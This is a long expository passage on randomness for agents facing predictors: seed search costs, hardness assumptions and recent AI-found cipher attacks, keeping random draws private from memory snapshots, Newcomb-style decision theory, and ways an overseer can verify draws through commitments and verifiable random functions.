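A predictor that tries every seed first has to see enough moves to recognise the right one. Each move rules out about half of the remaining wrong seeds, so after 148 rounds the chance that any wrong 128-bit seed still fits is about one in a million. Watching longer gives the predictor little more. Its problem is the number of seeds. Here is how long it would take to try them all at 10¹⁸ a second:

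| Seed length | Possible seeds | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1 microsecond |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 18 seconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹³ years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁵¹ years |

On average the predictor finds the seed halfway through its search. A million such machines would still need about 11 million years to try every 128-bit seed.

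These figures assume that every seed is equally likely. A poorly written program might generate a 128-bit seed from the time of day, measured in microseconds, which has only 86 billion possible values. At the same speed, the predictor would try them all in less than a microsecond.

A large quantum computer would shorten the search by using Grover's algorithm (1996), which finds one seed among N in about 0.79 × √N steps, each of which runs the generator. For a 128-bit seed, that is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps, which have to run one after another on the same machine. At a billion steps a second, the search would take about 460 years. At 10¹⁸ steps a second it would take 14 seconds, but no existing quantum computer comes near that speed. Splitting the seeds among a million machines would make the search only 1,000 times faster, because each machine's time is proportional to the square root of the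 number of seeds it searches.

Doubling the seed to 256 bits raises the number of quantum steps to 2.7 × 10³⁸, about as many as an ordinary search of 128-bit seeds needs. Longer seeds don't help a generator whose security depends on large numbers being hard to factor, since a quantum computer could factor them efficiently.

### How far to trust the hardness assumptions

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, the question of whether a computer can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions it can efficiently check. If it could (P = NP), it could invert any easily computed function one bit at a time. It would check whether some input beginning with 0 gives the required output, fix the first bit accordingly, and move on to the second.

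A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough, however, because it would show only that some problems have hard cases. A generator needs a problem that is hard for nearly every random seed. Quanta Magazine describes a result by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass about the problem of finding the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit. One-way functions exist if and only if this problem is hard on average, so an agent's protection depends on whether efficient opponents can spot hidden rules in strings.

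AI models settled many open problems in theoretical computer science in 2026, but the existence of either kind of generator remained unproved. Aaronson (2026) points out in *The Mathocalypse* that P ≠ NP was missing from the 372 results that OpenAI released in October. Also missing was P = BPP, the statement that coin tosses never make an efficient algorithm much more powerful. A proof that complexity-theoretic generators with logarithmic seeds exist would also prove P = BPP, because a deterministic program could try all the seeds and take a majority vote.

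Later that month, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had used as a hardness assumption. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster method with a computer-checked proof, and OpenAI announced another at about the same time.

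This matters for generators because finding a seed can be written as a 3-SAT problem, with variables for the seed and for each step of the generator's computation. But the new algorithms are still much slower than polynomial time, so they don't contradict the existence of one-way functions, and they don't help with problems of realistic size. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. The refutation rules out 3-SAT as the exponentially hard problem that complexity-theoretic generators require, though other candidates remain.

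The refutations matter more as evidence about how to judge such assumptions. People believe in one-way functions mainly because decades of work have failed to invert the leading candidates. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had the same kind of support, as did two half-century-old conjectures about the speed of basic algorithms, which Aaronson reports an Anthropic model refuted in October. An agent should therefore put less weight on an assumption's age than it could have a few years ago. Practical experience is more reassuring. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI already provides most of the benefits people hoped for from P = NP, while codes remain unbroken.

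### What AI has done to ciphers

In practice, an agent would probably use a standard cipher as its generator. With AES, it can use the seed as the key and encrypt the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each encrypted block gives 128 moves, so 79 blocks are enough for 10,000 rounds.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on a weakened form of AES. With a 128-bit key, AES repeats the same scrambling step 10 times, and researchers often study versions with fewer repetitions. Claude Mythos Preview made the best attack on the 7-step version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires the defender to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ blocks that the attacker chooses, and it doesn't work on the full cipher. The model also improved attacks on Salsa20, a cipher that is the kind of generator the agent needs, by less than tenfold. A tenfold speed-up is equivalent to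 shortening the seed by about 3.3 bits, and an 800-fold speed-up by about 9.6 bits.

The most damaging attack in the report was on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which let people check who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. This cut the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it.

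HAWK is a signature scheme, and the attack on it doesn't carry over to generators. A signature scheme has to publish a key that is mathematically related to the secret one, which gives an attacker a structure to study, whereas a generator publishes no such key. Even against HAWK, the new attack takes exponential time, and doubling the key length would restore the original security. Secure signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do, but the loss of one scheme is only weak evidence against one-way functions in general.

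The attack suggests how quickly an apparently sound design can fail. If someone found a way to halve the effective length of a 128-bit seed, as happened to HAWK's keys, the search would take 18 seconds instead of 11 trillion years. A 256-bit seed halved in the same way would still leave 2¹²⁸ possibilities. The longer seed takes 128 more coin tosses and guards against either this kind of attack or Grover's algorithm, but not the two combined.

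An agent can also run two generators of different designs, with independent seeds, and play heads when their outputs agree and tails otherwise. An efficient opponent that could beat the combination could also beat either generator alone, by choosing a seed for the other and running it itself. The agent is therefore safe as long as at least one design is sound.

So far, attacks have hurt public-key schemes the most. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* mentions SIKE, which was broken in 2022 with an hour of computation on an ordinary PC, and McEliece, which had withstood nearly 50 years of attacks. In August 2026, researchers using AI published an attack on McEliece that is estimated to need less computation than the official security threshold. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is the ideal time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because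 the new standards are still under review. He makes an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems, or if we live in "Minicrypt", the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world that has one-way functions but no public-key cryptography. Online shopping would suffer in Minicrypt, but an agent could still stretch its seed.

A well-studied cipher with a random 256-bit seed should protect an agent against any predictor limited to published methods. Its protection is less certain against an AI company or a government. Aaronson reports hearing that AI companies have begun discreetly testing whether their latest internal models can break important cryptographic systems, and an agent cannot know what they have found.

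### Why L = BPL doesn't settle the question

One of the proofs that OpenAI released in October shows that L = BPL, which might seem to answer the question about generators. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. BPL is the class that a program with the same amount of memory can solve if it may also toss coins and make occasional mistakes. Because the two classes are equal, tossing coins doesn't let a program with this much memory solve any additional problems.

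The L = BPL result concerns observers with very little memory. In a 10,000-round match, such a predictor might have a few dozen bits, too few to record even the last hundred moves. An ordinary laptop can store the whole match and test millions of rules against it. Whether a generator can withstand predictors like that depends on whether one-way functions exist, and L = BPL does not show whether they exist.

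Removing randomness from an algorithm is also a different task from hiding moves from an opponent. A deterministic program can replace a randomised one if it gives the same answers, no matter who else can run it. In matching pennies, an opponent who can run the program that chooses a player's moves can predict them.

### Unpredictable sequences without a seed

A sequence can also look random because it is hard to compute, even if it involves no secret. *Logical Induction* (2016) develops this idea for a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. The reasoner works like a market in which each statement's price is its probability, and no efficient trader can exploit these prices.

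The paper calls a sequence of statements pseudorandom with frequency p, relative to a class of observers, if no observer in the class can pick out an infinite subsequence in which the long-run share of true statements differs from p. (The full definition also lets observers give statements fractional weights.) Suppose the nth statement says that a certain digit of π is a 7, and these digits are too far out for the reasoner to compute in time. If the observers can't find a pattern in the digits either, the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 10 percent. The paper proves that the reasoner's probability for the nth statement on day n then approaches 10 percent, even though each statement is either true or false.

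An agent could use this by playing heads whenever some distant digit of π is even. It would have no seed to hide, but it would have to compute the digit before playing, and a predictor with as much time could compute it too. The digits therefore protect the agent only if it can do more computation than the predictor, as with a complexity-theoretic generator. The theorem also covers only the long run and gives no bound on how long the reasoner's probabilities take to settle.

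Hu (2008), in *Complexity and Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, considers two players without random bits who repeat a zero-sum game forever and care only about their long-run average payoffs. Each can use any strategy from its own set of computable functions. If both have the same set, and the single-round game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, the repeated game has no equilibrium, because each player could compute the other's moves and reply to them.

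Equilibria do exist if the players' sets are what Hu calls mutually complex, meaning that each player can compute a sequence that the other can't compress. Any description of the sequence's first T terms available to the other player must be at least T minus a constant in length. The players can then base pure strategies on these sequences and earn the same average payoffs as by mixing.

These strategies don't have to pass every test of randomness. Hu shows that a player in matching pennies can use a sequence in which heads make up at least half the moves after every round. An opponent that always bets on heads is never behind, but its average gain per round shrinks towards zero. As in *Logical Induction*, the sequence only needs to prevent the opponent from picking out a subsequence with different frequencies.

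Hu's result is hard to apply to real agents. It fails if the players value early rounds more than later ones, because an opponent can then profit from predicting a long enough opening stretch. His model also assumes that both players can compute everything an ordinary computer could with unlimited time, so no ordinary computer can generate a sequence that one of them can't compute. Two players with ordinary computers and unlimited time can compute exactly the same functions, and Hu proves that no equilibrium exists in that case.

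## Keeping bits private when the agent's code and memory can be read

A program has to keep its secret seed somewhere, usually in computer memory that other people can read. Whoever runs the computer can copy the program and its memory at any moment. A predictor with the program, the seed and enough time can run the generator and learn every draw in advance. A longer seed or a better generator doesn't help, because the predictor already has the seed.

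Suppose a predictor takes one such copy, or snapshot, of an agent. Whether it can forecast a later draw depends on when the bits come into existence, and from what:

- **Bits fixed before the snapshot.** If the agent tossed coins last week and saved the results, the snapshot contains them, however random the tosses were.
- **Bits computed after the snapshot from what it contains.** The agent's next pseudorandom bits aren't in the snapshot, but the predictor can compute them just as the agent does.
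- **Bits from physical noise after the snapshot.** Nothing in the snapshot determines how the thermal noise in a circuit will fluctuate a minute later, so the predictor knows only the agent's mix.

When a predictor can read the agent's code and memory, only noise keeps the agent's random bits private, and only until the predictor reads the memory again. In Newcomb's problem the predictor looks once and then seals the box, so the agent can draw its bits at any time after that and before it chooses. In matching pennies a predictor might read the agent's memory before every round, so the agent has to draw its bits between that reading and its move. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), a NIST standard, advises users to request only the bits they need for an immediate purpose, because stored bits can leak.

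### Recovering from a leak

An agent that can't collect fresh noise for every draw can reseed its generator, which means mixing in fresh noise from time to time. According to Barker and colleagues, someone who knew the generator's internal state before a reseed, but doesn't learn the new seed material, knows nothing about the state afterwards. Suppose a predictor copies the agent's memory once, halfway through 10,000 rounds of matching pennies. The predictor wins all 5,000 remaining rounds if the agent never reseeds, but if the agent reseeds every 100 rounds, it wins at most 100 rounds before it has to guess again.

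The agent has to add enough noise in a single step. The standard requires at least 128 fresh bits for a generator with 128-bit security. If the agent added only 10, the generator would have 1,024 possible new states, and by Budinich and Fortnow's bound, a predictor that searched them well would win an average of at least $90 in every 100 rounds.

The noise must also come from a source the predictor hasn't read. Reseeding from a second generator fails if the predictor has that generator's state too. Barker and colleagues distinguish physical sources, such as thermal noise, from non-physical ones, such as the system time, the contents of memory or a user's mouse movements. They consider physical sources generally more reliable, because it is hard to measure how unpredictable people and networks are. Physical sources are even more preferable when the predictor has a snapshot, because the snapshot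 includes the contents of memory, and the time of a reseed may be easy to guess.

Past draws are easier to protect. All the generators in the standard have backtracking resistance, which means their current state doesn't reveal their earlier output. If an agent picks a sealed bid at random, posts it and erases its record, a predictor that reads the agent's memory the next day can't recover the bid.

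### Choosing by a fact one hasn't worked out

An agent without a source of noise might base its choice on a fact it hasn't worked out yet. Neal's example is taking one box if the digits of one's phone number add up to an even number. Few people know whether theirs do, so the rule works like a coin toss for the person using it. But the answer was fixed when the phone company assigned the number, and anyone who knows the number and the rule can do the sum in seconds.

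The chooser therefore can't judge what the predictor knows from how uncertain she feels. In a single round of matching pennies, she would break even on average against a stranger and be certain to lose to an opponent who had added up the digits, and she couldn't tell which opponent she faced by examining her own thoughts. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that has added up the digits is using the visible-draw rule. Before she adds them up herself, she can expect $500,500 on average, about half of what she would get by simply taking one box.

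Neal also argues that an agent following CDT may sometimes have to randomise mentally in this way, because its reasoning never settles on one option. If so, Death's ability to foresee how the man breaks a tie depends on how closely Death can follow his thoughts.

Using a harder calculation to produce a draw can keep it private even from a predictor with a perfect snapshot of the agent's code and memory, but only if the agent can outcompute the predictor. The same condition applies to using distant digits of π.

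### When the agent can simulate the predictor

An agent with that much computing power doesn't need random bits in matching pennies. If it has the predictor's program and the predictor has no private bits, the agent can run the program to the end, see which side the predictor will play, and play the other. The predictor can't do the same because it runs out of time before it finishes simulating the agent. The agent then wins $1 every round, whereas a fair coin would only let it break even.

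Newcomb's problem turns out differently. In Gary Drescher's version, known as "agent simulates predictor", the agent can fully simulate the predictor, while the predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent runs the simulation and learns what is in the opaque box. Since the contents no longer seem to depend on its choice, it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. If the predictor could see that the agent would take only the opaque box, the agent would get $1,000,000.

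Vladimir Slepnev devised a formal model in which the agent can search through longer proofs than the predictor can, but the predictor uses stronger axioms, from which it can prove that the agent's axioms are sound. The agent looks for a proof that some action leads to the highest payoff, then the next highest, and so on, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. The predictor quickly proves that the agent will two-box, so it leaves the box empty. If the agent instead has the stronger axioms and the predictor the longer search, the agent one-boxes and gets the million.

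Being the better predictor can also hurt in bargaining. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a human and a powerful predictor each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, but only if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. The human expects the predictor to foresee her number and choose its best reply, so she writes 9. The predictor foresees this and writes 1. It would get more if the human knew it would write 5 regardless of what it foresaw, because her best reply would then be 5.

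### Staying predictable on purpose

Agent theorists Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski disagreed about what the stronger agent should do in Drescher's problem. Kosoy approaches the question through learning. If a predictor meets the agent repeatedly and bases its forecasts on the agent's record, an agent that cares about later rounds will learn that one-boxing leaves it better off. An agent that cares almost only about the present should two-box, unless it can bind itself in a way the predictor can see.

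Demski accepts this if the predictor's first forecast is no better than a guess. But he thinks a predictor could be right from the start by reasoning about similar cases, and an agent disposed to one-box would then earn more even in the first round. He adds that in the last round, the agent has no future rounds to give it a reason to one-box. If everyone can see which round is last, the argument for one-boxing may then also fail in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

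Kosoy doubts that the predictor could be reliable from the start, because an agent with far more computing power could work out any forecast and do the opposite. Demski replies that the agent could do this but has no particular reason to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. His reply is plausible in Newcomb's problem, where doing the opposite of a two-boxing forecast means taking only an empty box.

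Demski suggests that the agent should decide early. A slow predictor may be able to follow the first steps of the agent's deliberation even if it can't follow the rest. An agent that commits to one-boxing during those steps is predictable, and can still think about other things afterwards. It could learn to do this by spending the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind.

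Kosoy then showed how a learning agent might come to behave this way. In Kosoy's model, the agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has essentially the structure of Newcomb's problem. At the start of each round the predictor sees the agent's code, its memory and any random bits it will use. It simulates the agent and succeeds unless the agent runs programs that are too expensive for it to follow. If the simulation fails, the predictor might, for example, assume that the agent will defect. With Newcomb's payoffs, this works out as follows:

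| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs only cheap programs | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent runs an expensive program | $0 | $1,000 |

The agent doesn't need to understand the predictor fully. It can learn the simple rule that the predictor will cooperate if the agent cooperates and avoids programs that take a lot of computation. Following this rule guarantees the agent the payoff for mutual cooperation, which is the most it can get if nobody can exploit the predictor. The agent might also learn exactly how the predictor responds to each state of the agent's memory. But that knowledge doesn't tell the agent what state its memory will be in, so it guarantees only the payoff for mutual defection and gives the agent no reason to abandon the rule. The agent does have to be patient enough to learn, and open to the idea that running a program can itself affect its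 payoff.

The predictor penalizes long computations only because it can't follow them, and it treats any choice it can't forecast as a defection. So the problem isn't unfair in the same way as a ban on logarithms, though in both cases the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its choice. The agent is in much the same position as Bob in the trust game, who does best by sending a robot that Alice can predict, except that the agent gives up computation rather than random bits.

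### Keeping an agent unsure of its own choice

Kosoy has also used pseudorandomness for a purpose unrelated to privacy. To compare its options, an agent has to estimate what would happen if it took each one. If it is already certain it will stay in Damascus, estimating what would happen if it went to Aleppo means conditioning on an event of probability zero, and the result may be meaningless. Kosoy's remedy is to make the agent's choice depend on a calculation whose result the agent can't predict while deliberating.

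The construction starts from an ordinary way of drawing an action. Number the actions from 0 to n − 1 and give action *a* the probability q(a). For each action, draw a number h(a) evenly from between 0 and 1. Then go through the actions in order and take the first for which

q(a) / (q(a) + q(a + 1) + … + q(n − 1)) ≥ h(a).

If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.5 for the first action, 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the second and 1 for the third. The agent takes the first action with probability 0.5, the second with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the third with the remaining 0.2.

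Kosoy then replaces the random numbers with a fixed function of the problem the agent faces. The function has to look random to a class of time-limited algorithms, including those the agent uses to estimate its own behaviour. That means no algorithm in the class can pick out problems on which the function's values average noticeably differently from truly random ones. Kosoy proves that such functions exist by showing that a randomly chosen function almost certainly qualifies if the problems vary enough. The proof doesn't give a quick way to compute one.

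The main theorem applies when every action has a probability of at least ζ. The agent's estimate of its own choice takes the form of a matrix, and the matrix's lowest eigenvalue measures how close the agent is to ruling something out. Kosoy proves that, apart from a small average error, this eigenvalue is at least

ζⁿ / (n(n + 1)).

For two actions and ζ = 0.1, the guarantee is 0.01/6, or about 0.0017. An ideal estimate would reach 0.1, but any value clearly above zero keeps the agent's comparisons well defined. Another researcher compared the construction to an older idea called "playing chicken with the universe", in which an agent that proves it will take some action immediately takes a different one. Kosoy agreed that the construction more or less formalises that researcher's earlier ideas.

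The construction doesn't hide the draw from an outside predictor, since its function can be public and a predictor with enough time can compute it. Conversely, a player who has tossed a coin behind a screen and looked at it knows its own move, while the opponent still has to guess. Kosoy argues that a physical coin wouldn't work here, because the game theory to be built on the construction needs the uncertainty to be about a calculation.

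An agent that keeps its choice uncertain will sometimes choose badly. Under the proportional rule in Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent that must take both boxes at least 1 percent of the time loses at least $9,990 on average.

### Letting an overseer check a draw

An overseer is a party entitled to check what an agent does and why, often with access to its code and records. Random choices make this checking harder. *Accountable Algorithms*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes a hypothetical airport that searches 5 percent of travellers at random. A traveller who is searched can't tell whether she was selected at random or an official chose her.

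The computer scientist Joshua Kroll, writing for LSE, points out that an expert who reads a lottery program's published code can confirm that it asks for a random number, but not that the right person won. The number may depend on the time of day, network traffic or mouse movements, which nobody can recreate later.

The simplest remedy is for the agent to record its seed. An overseer can then rerun the program with the same seed and inputs and should get the same draws. This works only if the program takes all its randomness from the seed and the agent records anything else that affects the result, such as clock readings. The agent must also keep the record secret from its opponents until it has used the last draw. An overseer that holds the seed during play can predict the agent's choices, so it should receive the seed afterwards unless it needs to make those predictions.

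An agent that uses physical noise can record the bits as it draws them. The overseer can then check that the agent's actions follow from those bits, but not that the bits came from the noise source.

A recorded seed also doesn't show that the agent chose it fairly. An official who wants to search a particular traveller can try seeds until one selects her, which takes 20 attempts on average if the airport searches 5 percent of travellers. To prevent this, the agent has to fix its seed before it knows which choices the seed will produce.

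### Committing first and revealing later

A commitment scheme is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. The agent picks a random number R and publishes a short fingerprint of it, computed with a one-way function. Later it publishes R, and anyone can check that R matches the fingerprint. The fingerprint must hide R until then, and finding a second number with the same fingerprint must be infeasible. To commit to a single coin toss, the agent should add a long random string to the result before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, an opponent could compute the fingerprints of "heads" and "tails" and see which one matches.

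Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) reports how the computer scientist Ed Felten would use this at an airport. The security agency commits to R before the checkpoint opens, and the public can open the envelope at the end of the day. Varma's *Accountable algorithms* explains that the agency also chooses a second number, Q, in public, for example by rolling dice. The sum R + Q is the input to the program that picks whom to search.

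Keeping R secret prevents travellers from working out whom the program will pick, and adding the public Q prevents the agency from rigging the result, as long as the agency has committed to R before anyone knows Q. If Q is evenly distributed and the sum wraps around like the hours on a clock, the sum is also evenly distributed, whatever R the agency chose.

Dice rolled in public need witnesses, but there are other public sources of randomness. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, a public seed must be verifiable, unpredictable in advance and outside the control of anyone who might plausibly cheat. It mentions lottery results and the last digits of stock prices, which the Internet Engineering Task Force uses to select volunteers for a committee. Such a seed makes a draw fair, but on its own it gives no privacy once the result is public.

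Commit-and-reveal also needs a rule for agents that refuse to reveal what they committed to. An agent that has cheated would rather refuse, so the overseer should treat a refusal as proof of cheating.

### Verifiable random functions

An agent that plays thousands of rounds may want to prove that each draw was correct immediately after using it, without revealing the next. If it published the seed, everyone could check the past draws but also compute all the later ones. Micali, Rabin and Vadhan (1999), in *Verifiable Random Functions*, solve this by giving the agent a secret key and a matching public key. For any input, such as the round number, the agent can use the secret key to compute a random-looking value and a proof that the value is correct. Anyone with the public key can check the proof.

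Their definition has three main requirements:

- **Provability.** The agent can prove the correct value for every input.
- **Uniqueness.** For any public key, even one that the agent chose dishonestly, nobody can prove two different values for the same input.
- **Pseudorandomness.** An efficient tester may ask for values and proofs on any inputs it likes. It then names a new input and receives either the true value or a random string, and it can't tell which with a probability noticeably above one half.

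With earlier methods, the agent could commit to its seed and then prove each value correct without revealing anything else, but this required either exchanging messages with the overseer or using a shared random string. If the agent picked the string, it might be able to prove false values, and if the overseer picked it, the proofs might leak the seed.

The construction by Micali and colleagues relies on the difficulty of taking roots in modular arithmetic. The public key contains a number r and a number m that is the product of two secret primes. Each input i has its own prime exponent e, larger than m, and the agent computes the v for which

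vᵉ = r (mod m).

This is easy for someone who knows the factors of m but, if m is large, infeasible for anyone else, as far as anyone knows. Checking v takes only one exponentiation. In a toy example with m = 33 and r = 2, exponent 37 gives v = 8 and exponent 43 gives v = 29. With a large enough m, seeing the first value wouldn't help an opponent find the second. Two more steps turn these values into random-looking bits and allow inputs of any length.

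In *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues specify practical VRFs based on RSA and on elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break both. The elliptic-curve version guarantees uniqueness for any key, but the RSA version does so only if the agent generated its keys properly. An overseer that didn't watch the agent generate its keys should therefore insist on the elliptic-curve version.

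Uniqueness doesn't stop an agent from choosing a key that gives the outputs it wants. If it knows that the inputs will be 1, 2, 3 and so on, it can get the ten bits it wants by trying about 1,000 keys. Adding a public random number to each input prevents this, provided that the number is chosen after the agent has registered its key. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) describes a stronger property called unbiasability, which means that someone who controls several keys and withholds some of the outputs still can't skew the results, as long as the inputs are random.

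### What a snapshot does to checkable draws

Any method that fixes draws in advance is vulnerable to a predictor that can read the agent's memory. The table lists what each method requires and what such a predictor would learn from a snapshot taken just before play.

| Method | Published before play | What the overseer needs afterwards | What the snapshot gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded seed | Nothing | Program, seed and inputs | Every draw from that seed |
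| Recorded noise | Nothing | The recorded bits | Nothing about later draws |
| Commit-and-reveal | Fingerprint of R | R, Q and the program | R, and every draw once Q is public |
| Verifiable random function | Public key | Each value and its proof | Every draw with that key |

Verifiable random functions are the most exposed because their secret key stays the same. Goldberg and colleagues warn that the outputs don't look random to anyone who knows the key. A predictor that copies it can compute both past and future draws, whereas a generator with backtracking resistance would at least keep past draws secret.

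An agent that must keep its random bits private but also let others check them can combine late noise with a commitment. In each round of matching pennies, the agent waits until the predictor has read its memory, then draws R from physical noise and publishes a fingerprint of R. Someone else then tosses a public coin for Q, and the agent plays heads if R + Q is even. The predictor must move knowing Q but not R. After the round, the agent reveals R, and the overseer can confirm that the agent neither changed its draw nor chose the result.
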